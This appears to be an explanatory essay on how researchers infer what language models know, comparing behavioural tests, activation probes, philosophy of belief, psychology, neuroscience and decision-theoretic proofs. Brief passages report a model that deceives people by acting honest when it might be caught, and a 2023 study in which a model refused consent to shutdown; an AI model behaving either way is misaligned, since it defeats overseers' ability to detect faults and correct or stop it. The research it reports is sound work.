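# Inferring what a language model knows from its behaviour and from its internals

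## What it means to ask what a language model knows

A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next, and writes by adding one piece after another. Researchers can investigate what it knows with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, or with white-box methods, which read or alter the numbers inside it. The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a small model that answered YES to every question on a test, even though its activations, the numbers it computed on the way to each answer, separated the true cases from the false ones.

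Whether that model knew the answers depends on what "know" means, and people in this field use the word in several ways. It also depends on how much of the model one can see, so we first explain how a language model works.

### From text to answer

A model starts by cutting its input into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments that mean nothing by themselves. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and sends the vectors through a stack of layers, which change each vector according to the text before it. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features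 if "baseball" came earlier. The vector that a layer computes while processing a given input is called an activation or, in many papers, a "hidden state".

The model uses its last activation to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose YES has a logit of 3, NO has a logit of 1, and every other token is far below. YES then gets e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88 percent. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 103 and 101 would give the same 88 percent. The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

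The weights, usually billions of fixed numbers, determine how one vector turns into the next. Training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well over a vast amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use it to make models follow instructions and favour the kind of answer human raters prefer. Those raters see only the answers, as Villuri and colleagues point out, so nothing in the process directly supervises the activations. This is a reason to suspect that a model's answers could differ from what its activations represent, but it doesn't prove that they do.

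An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. A program around the model runs the commands it writes and feeds the results back as new text. An agent's actions, like its words, are evidence of what it knows, and they can be just as hard to interpret. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) cites figures from 11,583 attempts by coding agents to repair software. In 27 percent of the failures, the agent opened a file that needed a change and never changed it. Opening the file suggests that the agent had found the right place, but the missing edit suggests that it hadn't, or that it failed in some quite different way. We can't tell which from these figures.

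### Levels of access

Someone who uses a chatbot on a web page sees only text. Some companies also give paying customers the logits, or the probabilities computed from them, at least for the top few tokens. Text and logits are both outputs, so a method that uses only these is still a black-box method. Activations are mostly available only to people who run the model themselves, either because they work for the developer or because the developer has published the weights. Anyone with the weights can compute the outputs and activations, and can also change the model.

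*Claim Laundering* (2026) studies models that judge whether an agent's last step took effect. In the open models, the hidden states held better evidence of failure than the model's final score. A commercially hosted model called Jev gave weak scores in some of the same settings, but outsiders could not check whether its hidden states held better evidence too, because they had no access to them.

Weights and activations might also contain different kinds of belief, which Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares to two kinds of human belief. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a network would store a standing belief like that in its weights. Its activations would contain the equivalent of a judgment that a person is making right now.

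The model computes its logits from its final activation and its answer from the logits, so information can get lost along the way but cannot appear from nowhere. Ravulapalli and Chadha write this as

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where Z is the right answer, R the final activation, S the logits, Ẑ the answer the model gives, and H the uncertainty about Z that remains for an ideal observer who sees the thing after the bar. Their toy example is worth working through. Let the right answer be 0 or 1, equally often. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0, and gives answer 1 a logit of Z − 2, which comes to −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Both are below zero, so the model answers 0 every time. Yet anyone who can see the second logit can read off the right answer without a single mistake.

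A classifier that reads the activations could be right on every question this model gets wrong and still have found nothing that the logits lacked. To show that a researcher needed the activations, the classifier has to be more accurate than predictions made from the logits, not just more accurate than the model's answers. Even then, the inequality applies to ideal observers, while real classifiers have limited data and can miss information that is there.

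None of these levels includes the text the model learned from. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds it, using the OLMo 2 models because their developer published the whole training corpus. Researchers can search the corpus to check whether a model that fails on a fact ever saw that fact in training. Without the corpus, a fact the model never saw and a fact it learned but can't retrieve look much the same from outside.

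### AUC and correlation

This research often uses AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions, and the score is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. The two questions whose right answer is YES score 4.0 and 3.1, and the two whose right answer is NO score 3.4 and 2.0. Three of the four pairs of a true and a false case are in the right order (3.1 against 3.4 is the exception), so the AUC is 0.75. However, all four scores are above zero, so the model says YES every time and gets half the questions right. If we use the bare answers as the score, every pair is a tie, which counts as half, and the AUC is 0.5. AUC measures how well a score orders the cases, but not whether the model's own cutoff is in a sensible place.

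Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 to 1. Suppose a model puts its confidence at 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent in four subjects and gets 50, 55, 75 and 80 percent of the questions right. The ordinary correlation is about 0.96, and the rank correlation, which uses only the order, is exactly 1. The model is still overconfident in every subject, by 5 to 15 percentage points, so a high correlation doesn't show that its confidence is accurate. It also doesn't show what causes what.

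### Three things "the model knows P" can mean

In the plainest sense, a language model knows something if it consistently answers questions about it correctly. This is expressed knowledge. Consistency matters because models often draw their answers at random, so a single right answer may be luck. Ye and colleagues therefore ask each question many times and record the share of responses that give the most common answer. But a model can be fairly consistent and still mostly wrong. They tested the smallest of their three OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions about events after its release, which they chose because the models had failed them in open-ended form. It picked the right option 34 percent of the time, while its most common answer to a question made up about 74 percent of its responses.

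Consistency also has to hold across different kinds of question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60 percent and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. People do this too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Whether incoherence rules out belief therefore depends on how much of it there is.

A second meaning of "the model knows P" is that P can be decoded from the model's activations. This is encoded knowledge, and researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from activations. Villuri and colleagues define "knows" this way. In their definition, a model knows something at a given layer to the degree that a simple linear classifier can predict it from that layer's activation. They use "expresses" for what can be predicted from the model's answer, and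 they measure both by AUC.

It is a stretch to say that a model knows whatever a probe can find in its internals. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* gives the example of a person who can't recognise German verbs and a mind-reader who knows German. By combining the brain's reactions to various letter combinations, the mind-reader could find a pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb. The person still doesn't know what a German verb looks like, because the knowledge of German came from the mind-reader. Researchers keep their probes simple to avoid this problem, but a simple probe can also detect the wrong thing. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe sorted three kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but the format of the tasks explained all of that accuracy.

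Even a signal that tracks the right distinction may have no effect on what the model does. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six ways of reading from a model whether a named entity is real or made up. One is the length of the vector that the model looks up for the name, which tends to be smaller for unknown names and is available before the first layer runs. The paper stresses that none of the six readings establishes whether the signal affects the model's behaviour.

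In the most demanding sense, a model knows P only if it both encodes P and uses it. Chalmers relates these two conditions to theories of what mental states represent. A unit in a network carries information about cats if it becomes active when there are cats in the input. If researchers amplify that unit and the model starts talking about cats, that is evidence of use. Many philosophers now want a theory to include both information and use, because information works badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use is often compatible with several interpretations of what a state represents.

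Finding that a model uses a concept is not enough to show what it believes. In Chalmers's example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" may both be active in a model that is representing "don't kill humans". A model can also represent a whole proposition as a goal or a supposition without treating it as true.

### Belief as a pattern and belief as an inner state

Philosophers first had this argument about people. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) starts from the idea that a person either believes there is milk in the fridge or doesn't, depending on some physical state of the brain. On this view, believing something is like having a virus, in that outsiders can make good guesses from the symptoms, but a physiologist who looked inside could overrule any conclusion reached by a black-box method.

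Dennett instead proposes treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On his account, any system for which this strategy works reliably is a believer, and it believes P if P appears in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour. One objection is that a lectern would then count as a believer, since we can predict its behaviour perfectly by assuming it wants to stay where it is. The reply is that we learn nothing from that interpretation, because we already knew what the lectern would do. Donald Davidson's approach is similar. As Chalmers describes it, Davidson's interpreter has to work out beliefs, desires and meanings from the facts about behaviour alone.

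This can be turned into an experiment on language models. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently framed questions about each case, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions had the held-out replies in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and for weaker models much less often. By Dennett's criterion, this is about as direct as evidence of belief gets, at least for decisions of this kind.

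The other camp holds that a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role. On this view, to believe P is to have a representation of P that is ready for use in drawing inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view. The entry also includes a good test case for each side. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a neighbour with ordinary beliefs. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo has those beliefs, whatever is going on inside him. But a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong, and takes care never to show it, seems to have that belief despite the misleading behaviour.

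On Dennett's and Davidson's views, black-box evidence ultimately settles what a model believes. A probe is useful if it helps predict what the model will do, but a decodable signal that never affects behaviour is not a belief. The relevant behaviour is broad, however. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a closely related view, dispositionalism, on which what a system believes depends on what it would do across many actual and possible circumstances. A single test on which a model says YES to everything therefore shows little about what it knows. If the model would answer correctly when the questions were worded differently, the best interpretation might still be that it knows the answers.

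For those who think of beliefs as inner states, white-box methods settle whether a model has a belief. Researchers need to read activations to find a state with the right content, and alter them to test whether that state functions as a belief. The truth could be decoded from the activations of the model that always said YES, which is some evidence of the right content but no evidence that the state functions as a belief. Most probe results show only that knowledge is encoded, which by itself satisfies neither camp.

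The camps are closer in practice than they sound. Dennett argues that meeting the behavioural criterion heavily constrains a system's internals. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank, but once it has eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it has very few other possible uses. The camps disagree mainly about cases where two interpretations predict behaviour about equally well. Dennett says there may then be no fact about which beliefs the system has, while a strict realist says there is one that the interpreter has missed.

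The philosopher David Lewis asked how to get from all the physical facts about a man named Karl to Karl's beliefs. He did not think of this as a real-life task, because nobody has all those facts about a person. Chalmers notes that researchers can have nearly all the facts about an artificial network. However, they have no agreed theory for inferring the network's beliefs from those facts.

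## The comparison with psychology and neuroscience

Psychologists and neuroscientists tried to work out what goes on in minds long before language models existed, with much worse access to the facts than AI researchers have. Many AI researchers hope to borrow their methods, or at least avoid repeating their mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* makes the usual comparison, likening black-box research to behavioural psychology and white-box research to neuroscience.

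### Studying models as psychologists study people

Interpretability, the study of models' internals, was already known as neuroscience for AI when Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2022 that more people should work on a counterpart to empirical psychology, learning how models work purely from what they do. Shlegeris wanted researchers to spend a great deal of time writing with models and to run small experiments on models of many sizes. They might test whether a model can finish "Grass is green, egg yolk is", or how much less reliably it repeats a name from 100 tokens back than one from 50 tokens back. They would also alter a passage a little at a time to see whether the model had made sense of it or was relying on a shortcut.

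Shlegeris was studying the internals of a small 12-layer model at the time, and thought behavioural work would help with that too, since it is easier to look for a mechanism once someone has found a behaviour worth explaining. Developers could also use the investigators' knowledge to write inputs that tempt a model to misbehave, and then train it not to. But a model that deceives people well will act like an honest one whenever it is likely to be caught, and Shlegeris did not expect behavioural work alone to solve that problem.

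It was also unclear how much studying one model would reveal about the next. Shlegeris guessed that models learn the features of English roughly in order of how much they help with prediction, so two models that predict equally well should have learned similar features. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could check this by plotting the probability each model assigned to each correct token in the same text.

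Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, turned a similar idea into a research programme that treats models as participants in psychology experiments. The experiments are meant to reveal how a model does a task, whereas benchmarks measure how well it does it. The researcher reasons that a model with a certain ability or representation would respond one way, and a model without it another. Much of the work goes into designing a control condition that rules out other reasons for the first response. A model with the ability may also give the second response, just as people who can add still get sums wrong. Hagendorff and colleagues put less trust in asking models about themselves. Answers to personality questionnaires change so much with the prompt that they describe the model only under that particular prompt.

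They give several reasons for starting from behaviour. Behaviour is what users encounter, and it is often too complex to predict from current knowledge of the internals. Behavioural experiments also work as well on a huge model as on a small one, and outsiders can run them on commercial models whose internals are secret.

Hagendorff and colleagues defend the programme's use of psychological vocabulary. They distinguish "thin" descriptions, which mention only a network's internals, from "thick" ones, which use psychological terms even if nobody has found a matching internal state. We routinely explain each other's behaviour in thick terms without knowing anything about the neurons involved. This defence is close to Dennett's view of belief, and people who think beliefs are inner states will object to both for the same reason.

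### Studying models as neuroscientists study brains

Other researchers drew on neuroscience. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) traces mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network by its internal causal parts, to the analogy with the brain and to the kind of explanation neuroscientists already used. Some of the methods are almost the same. Andy Zou, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told a model to lie or to tell the truth and compared the resulting activations. In Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*, Zou likens this to a brain scan. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a linear probe is essentially what neuroscientists call multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which a classifier learns to predict, for example, which object a person is looking at from the pattern of activity across a scan.

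Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the two fields have also made similar mistakes. Neuroscientists found single neurons that responded to faces and at first thought such cells explained how the brain represents objects. They later turned to patterns across many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode details of a task from the population after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for those details. Researchers studying image-recognition networks then found units that responded to recognisable objects, and learned only afterwards that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task.

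Another example from Hu and colleagues illustrates the difference between encoded knowledge and knowledge in use. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how the person will categorise it. So even in people, who know what a chair is, much of the information a classifier can find has no clear connection with their behaviour.

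### Marr's three levels

The comparison so far pairs psychology with behaviour and neuroscience with internals. The neuroscientist David Marr instead distinguished three questions about a system: what problem it solves, what representations and procedure it uses to solve it, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. One of his examples was a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which items are entered. It might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or it might work in binary, and either procedure could run on gears or transistors. Answering one of the questions narrows down the answers to the others but doesn't determine them.

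*Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for studying models by level of analysis.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Methods for language models, as sorted by Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Addition | Predictions from the training objective; comparison with ideal answers, such as the laws of probability |
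| Algorithmic | With what representations and procedure? | Adding digits from the right and carrying | Behavioural experiments, including patterns of errors and judgments of similarity |
| Implementation | In what physical parts? | Gears or transistors | Altering activations, finding circuits, breaking activations down into simpler features |

At the computational level, the most useful fact about a language model is that it was trained to predict text. This suggests that it will do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. When researchers asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Testing it only on lists of 30 letters would therefore have greatly overestimated its ability to count.

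Experiments on visual search show how behaviour can be evidence at the algorithmic level. Ananthaswamy's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* describes tests on four models from 2023 and 2024 that accept images. The models found a green dot among red dots equally well however many red dots there were, but their accuracy at finding a green L among green Ts and red Ls fell quickly as the number of letters rose. People can do the second task by checking the letters one at a time, and they fail in much the same way when they have to answer too fast to do that. Without examining any activations, the researchers inferred that the models take in the whole image at once and mix up the features of different objects.

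Unlike Ku and colleagues, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) places white-box methods at the algorithmic level. Davies and Khakzar point out that, without interpretation, one can say at that level only that the representations are vectors and the algorithm is the network's arithmetic, which is true of every network and explains nothing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as hardware. If a network's units are its hardware, anything that measures them belongs at the implementation level. But people who train a probe usually want to learn what the model represents, which is an algorithmic question. Behavioural experiments can address the same question, so the two kinds of evidence can directly support or contradict each other.

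### A second cognitive revolution

Davies and Khakzar use Marr's levels as part of a larger historical argument. Behaviourism, the dominant school of academic psychology in the 1950s, held that stimulus and response could fully explain what people do, without inner states. Behaviourists could not explain how children acquire language, how people solve problems or how working memory functions. In the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and information processing, a change known as the cognitive revolution. Davies and Khakzar think that most deep learning research still makes the behaviourist assumption, and that interpretability now has the tools to replace it.

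"The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability" divides mechanistic interpretability into semantic interpretation, which looks for what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which looks for the operations it performs on those representations. Suppose a model reads "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" and continues with "ley". A semantic account might show that the model represents Vernon and Petunia as members of one family. An algorithmic account might show that it finds the earlier "Durs" and copies what came next. The algorithmic account explains the answer without any knowledge of the family, so finding that the model also represents the family would not show that it used this knowledge here.

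In both kinds of work, it is hard to choose what to look for. A researcher who trains probes has to pick the properties in advance, and may pick ones that matter to people but that the model doesn't use. Some newer methods find recurring features automatically, but somebody then has to interpret them, and one study produced up to 34 million. Researchers looking for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out an operation, had a similar difficulty. For every circuit that Davies and Khakzar knew of in a full-sized language model, researchers had needed a complete description of the algorithm before they could find it. Several circuits may also explain the same behaviour equally well.

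The cognitive revolution is a weaker argument for white-box methods than it first appears. The psychologists who overthrew behaviourism could not read mental representations from the brain, and inferred them largely from behaviour. Ku and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people confirmed "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly". Psychologists took this as evidence that we store singing with canaries and flying with birds, so confirming the second sentence takes an extra step. They rejected a theory that left out inner states, but they kept the behavioural experiments. Machine psychologists also use behaviour to infer what happens inside a model, so they aren't behaviourists in this sense. Davies and Khakzar themselves call the study of behaviour and the study of internals complementary.

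### How models differ from people and brains

A neuroscientist can record from only a small share of the neurons in a brain, and only for a limited time. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can get the response of every neuron to as many inputs as they like. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists this advantage first in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can also change any weight, or copy activations from one run of the model into another. The computer scientist David Bau told Scientific American that they can run a network millions of times and don't need a consent form. The model doesn't remember earlier runs unless someone puts them in its input, so researchers can repeat the same test a thousand times without practice or boredom affecting the results.

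Unlike a study of a thousand people, a thousand runs of one model show only how that model tends to answer, not whether another model trained in the same way would do the same. Ananthaswamy reports that researchers at Princeton have proposed borrowing a standard remedy from psychology by training perhaps 30 copies of a model from different random starting points and testing them all. If the copies' scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, one copy's score would be a poor guide to how that kind of model performs. Doing this with the largest models would be extremely expensive.

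Researchers can sometimes trace what a model learned from, which is almost impossible with a person. Scientific American describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic asked a model with 52 billion parameters whether it consented to being shut down. The model refused and wrote that it enjoyed living. When the researchers searched for the training texts that had contributed to this answer, they found a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which humans are abandoning the computer Hal, and a story about a man dying in the desert. The researchers described the answer as role-play, and these sources make that look more likely than a wish to survive, which the answer alone might have suggested.

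Models are also harder to study because they learn from human writing. Their training text includes published psychology tests, the usual answers, and discussions of what the answers mean. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise many early studies for giving models the original tests word for word. GPT-3 showed some of the reasoning biases that psychologists had found in people, and these largely disappeared in later models. The later models may have reasoned better, or they may have seen the tests along with the right answers, and we can't tell which from the scores. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend keeping the structure of a test but changing its wording, characters and order. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, also advises testing models on new items.

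New test items stop a model from reciting memorised answers, but they don't address the more general problem that the model has learned from a vast amount of text about how people see, feel and decide. When GPT-3 rated how similar pairs of musical notes were, its ratings fell as the notes moved apart and rose again when they were an octave apart, as people's do. GPT-3 had never heard a note, so it must have picked up this pattern from text. The ratings are decent evidence of how it represents pitch, but their match with human ratings is not evidence that it arrived at them the way people do. Descriptions of minds raise the same difficulty, which neuroscientists don't face when they study mice. A model that writes about its doubts may be reporting an internal state or reusing the way people write about their own doubts.

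### The microprocessor study

If neuroscientists are short mainly of data, then language models should be easy to understand, because their data are complete. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data are enough by studying the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game console. Another team had photographed the 6502 and mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as its behaviours and the transistors as its neurons.

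They also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like, because computer science students learn one. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. They wanted to test whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this description.

They first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, while 200 mattered to two games and 186 to only one. The transistors in the last group perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and are not specific to any game. A similar result in a brain might have been interpreted as evidence of an area specialised for one game, such as Donkey Kong.

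Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond most to certain sights. Jonas and Kording present five such transistors as examples, and knew that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a real brain, but these were by-products of the computation. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

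Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns closely tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This was the study's closest equivalent to a successful probe. The chip depends on these signals, but finding them explained very little about how it processes information.

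The study is good evidence that complete access to a system does not by itself produce understanding. Quanta Magazine draws much the same conclusion about language models, whose activations and weights are all available but still don't explain how the models work. The study is less discouraging about the narrower question of what a system encodes, since the compression method did find real signals. The errors came from inferring the function of individual transistors. A transistor's activity correlated with brightness although it had a different function, and a game could depend on a transistor that wasn't specialised for that game.

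Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have done better with tasks that isolate a single computation, or with a theory that gave them reason to look for adders. People who study language models can design such tasks more easily, because they can write whatever prompts they like, while the simulated chip only started up games. But they have less basis for a theory of what to look for, because nobody designed the procedures that a network learns in training, whereas engineers designed the chip's adders. Disabling parts of a network can also mislead researchers in the opposite way from disabling parts of the chip. On the chip, disabling a single transistor stopped every game in 44 percent of cases. In a network, other parts sometimes take over the work of a disabled part, so an important part can look unimportant.

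Neuroscience can also benefit from work on artificial networks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists should test their methods on artificial networks first. Interpretability researchers can similarly train a known fact or habit into a model and check whether their methods find it.

### Which discipline to follow

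The best reason to follow psychology is its experience with controls. Psychologists have spent decades learning how people can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, and language models pass tests for the wrong reasons at least as often as people do. Psychological questionnaires are less useful. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) warns that many psychological tasks rely on assumptions and cultural context that don't transfer cleanly to machines. For example, a question about enjoying parties assumes that the respondent has been to one. No behavioural test, however well controlled, can distinguish two models that would behave identically on every input researchers can try.

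Neuroscience offers methods that can, at least in principle, tell such models apart, but its record is less encouraging. Ku and colleagues note that work at the implementation level has struggled to explain higher cognition in the brain. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) discusses attempts to map the brain's wiring in full, such as the Human Connectome Project. Scientists expected the maps to explain mental abilities, but they mostly didn't, partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one ability. Vilas and colleagues see the same mistake in interpretability when researchers find a part of a model that affects some behaviour and treat its location as the explanation.

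This makes neuroscience more valuable for its warnings than for its techniques. Its practical obstacle was getting access to the brain, which is barely a problem for a model whose weights are available, but its difficulty in getting from measurements to explanations applies fully to models. The most promising precedent that Vilas and colleagues describe used both psychology and neuroscience. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what each circuit did only after researchers had worked out, from theory and experiments, what steps speech processing requires.

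## What can be proved about inferring beliefs from behaviour

A choice is evidence of what an agent believes, but it also depends on what the agent wants, so inferring the beliefs requires separating them from the desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view, which some people dispute, that beliefs and desires together completely determine what an agent chooses. Two sets of theorems from 2025 seem to conflict on how much behaviour can then reveal. One set shows that a capable agent's choices reveal an accurate model of its environment, while the other shows that full knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment often does little to narrow down its behaviour in another.

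### Many explanations of the same choices

Suppose a model decides which patients to test for kidney disease, and weights a missed case r times as heavily as an unnecessary test. It should test a patient whenever the odds of disease multiplied by r exceed 1. If it orders a test, it may have put the odds at 1 to 4 with r = 9, or at 3 to 2 with r = 1. Observing its decisions for more patients doesn't show which odds it uses, because a second model that doubled the odds for every patient and halved r would order exactly the same tests.

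One response is to ask about the beliefs separately. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), researchers asked language models for probabilities as well as decisions, and worked out which losses would best explain the decisions. The results changed little when they asked for the probabilities in other ways, but the method still assumes that the probabilities a model states match its beliefs.

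The problem gets worse if the agent makes mistakes. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and failing, or may be trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing an agent's behaviour in any number of environments can't uniquely determine its goal and its way of pursuing it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some wrong ones are simple too, and acting on them could have very bad results. They conclude that we need assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as that chess players usually want to win.

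*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes its assumptions explicit. It starts with prior probabilities for a model's preferences and for the ways its decisions might go wrong, then updates both together on the model's choices in games. If several combinations of preferences and errors fit those choices, the estimate of the preferences stays uncertain, as it should. But the estimate still depends on the priors and on which kinds of error the researchers allowed for.

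Decision theorists solved this more neatly by offering the same prize either way. Suppose someone can choose between winning £100 if a patient has kidney disease and winning £100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 30 of the urn's 100 balls are red. Betting on the patient suggests that they think the chance of disease is above 30 percent, and varying the number of red balls would locate their belief more exactly. This assumes that the money is worth the same to them whether or not the patient is ill. The statistician Leonard Savage generalised the approach by proving that if an agent's preferences among all possible acts satisfy certain axioms, the agent behaves as if it had one particular set of probabilities and utilities.

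These needn't be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out, although they may be the best explanation of its preferences. They also needn't reflect anything the agent has learned, since one might be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random.

### Extracting a world model from choices

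In *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the researcher sets the goals, so only the beliefs are unknown. The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. For each state and action, each possible next state has a fixed probability. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

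A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate, d, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If d is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, the agent achieves it at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem assumes this bound holds for every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only n of those goals.

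If the maintenance robot is competent and goes to look for an engineer, that was probably the likelier way to succeed. The proof uses either-or choices like this to recover one probability at a time. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 70 percent of the time, and a researcher wants to recover that number. The researcher gives the robot two alternatives for ten pulls of the lever: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot must commit to one with its first action, say by turning left for the first and right for the second.

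The chance of "more than r" falls from 65 percent at r = 6 to 38 percent at r = 7, so "at most r" becomes the likelier side. An ideal robot therefore switches sides at r = 7, which gives the researcher the probability they wanted, 7 out of 10. The researcher needs only the robot's first action for each value of r, and never has to see it pull the lever.

A less reliable robot might switch a little early or late. With d = 0.4 it could still go for "more than 7", since 38 percent is just over 60 percent of 62 percent, and the estimate would then be 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is never larger than

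√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Each trial takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one more, so depth n allows (n − 1)/2 trials. The bound is the standard deviation of the success rate over that many trials, divided by √(1 − d). For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 (25 trials) and about 0.033 at n = 501 (250 trials).

The error can be small even when the failure rate is high. With d = 0.9 and n = 501, it is at most 0.1. Rare events are a bigger problem. If P is 0.01, an agent with d = 0.1 and n = 51 can be off by 0.021, about twice P, so it could be competent in this sense and still know very little about rare accidents.

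The method recovers nothing from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. If a robot has to open the gate with its next action and picks lever A over lever B, A is at least as likely to work, but its probability of working could be anything from 0 to 1. Goals with several steps let the researcher compare an outcome with repetitions of itself or its opposite. These repetitions provide a numerical scale, much as the urn does.

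*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) does this with simpler questions, such as whether the agent would rather try for one success or for three failures in a row. If the probability of success is 0.3, the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.34, so the agent should prefer three failures to one success. The probability of four failures in a row is only about 0.24, so the agent should prefer one success to four failures. If the agent always chooses correctly, these two choices alone show that the probability of success is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

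Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as language models usually do. For these agents the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would get at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. In the example with P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 at n = 51, and from 0.033 to about 0.046 at n = 501.

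The theorem also holds for agents that can't tell which state they are in, as long as the goals are about the real states. After the first action, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random, so it only needs to know which alternative is more likely. If the goals are about what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

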